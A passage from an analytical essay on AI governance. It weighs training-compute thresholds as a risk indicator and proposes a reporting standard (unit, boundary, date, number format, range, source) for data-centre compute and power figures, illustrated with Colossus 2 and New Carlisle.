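Heim and Koessler mention, as one alternative, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 would just exceed it, and Llama 3.1 405B would not. Regulators would need developers' reports to keep such a threshold current, because outsiders no longer know the size of the largest run.

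The dispute is about how well training compute indicates risk, not how well it measures scale. Both sides agree that it should not be the only measure. The argument for compute as an easy-to-apply first filter is persuasive where regulators can also examine models below the threshold, as the EU Act allows. But it does not justify using one model's training compute to represent the whole industry.

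### A minimal reporting standard

Most of the accounting gaps in the seven cases would not have arisen if each figure had come with a few labels. Six are enough: unit, boundary, date, number format, range and source. Here they are for Colossus 2:

| | Compute stock | Hardware efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1,112,000 | 2.3 trillion | 946 |
| Unit | H100e | Operations per second per watt | MW |
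| Boundary | Chips in operation at the site | IT power | IT power |
| Date | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Number format | 8-bit, without sparsity | 8-bit, without sparsity | Not applicable |
| Range | Within a factor of 1.3 (80% chance) | 2.3 to 2.7 trillion | Within a factor of 1.4 (80% chance) |
| Source | Chip counts in SpaceX's filing | Calculated from the other two | SpaceX's filing, plus 14% for the network |

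The ranges for compute and power are Epoch AI's general margins, while the range for efficiency covers only uncertainty about whether SpaceX's power figure already includes the network.

Even careful sources can mislead when they omit these labels. A summary of findings by Epoch AI calls New Carlisle the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 GW of capacity, but it doesn't give a date or say whether the capacity is IT or facility power. The figures match the site in March 2026, when it had 910 MW of IT power, or 1.09 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's default PUE for Amazon. Comparing the 1.1 GW with Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power would make New Carlisle seem 16% larger, although its IT power was 4% lower.

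A training run needs three more entries: its training compute, with a note on whether this includes reinforcement learning and other later stages; its utilisation, based on the same number format as the chips' rated speed; and its energy use, marked as either measured or calculated from compute.

The standard would require little new work from analysts. Epoch AI's table of chip sales already gives dates, sources and 90% ranges for the number of chips, their H100e and their combined TDP. It would mainly need a note that TDP excludes power used by the rest of the building, and a column for the number format. Companies would have to change more, since a figure such as OpenAI's 1.9 GW currently comes without a boundary, a range or the types of chip included.
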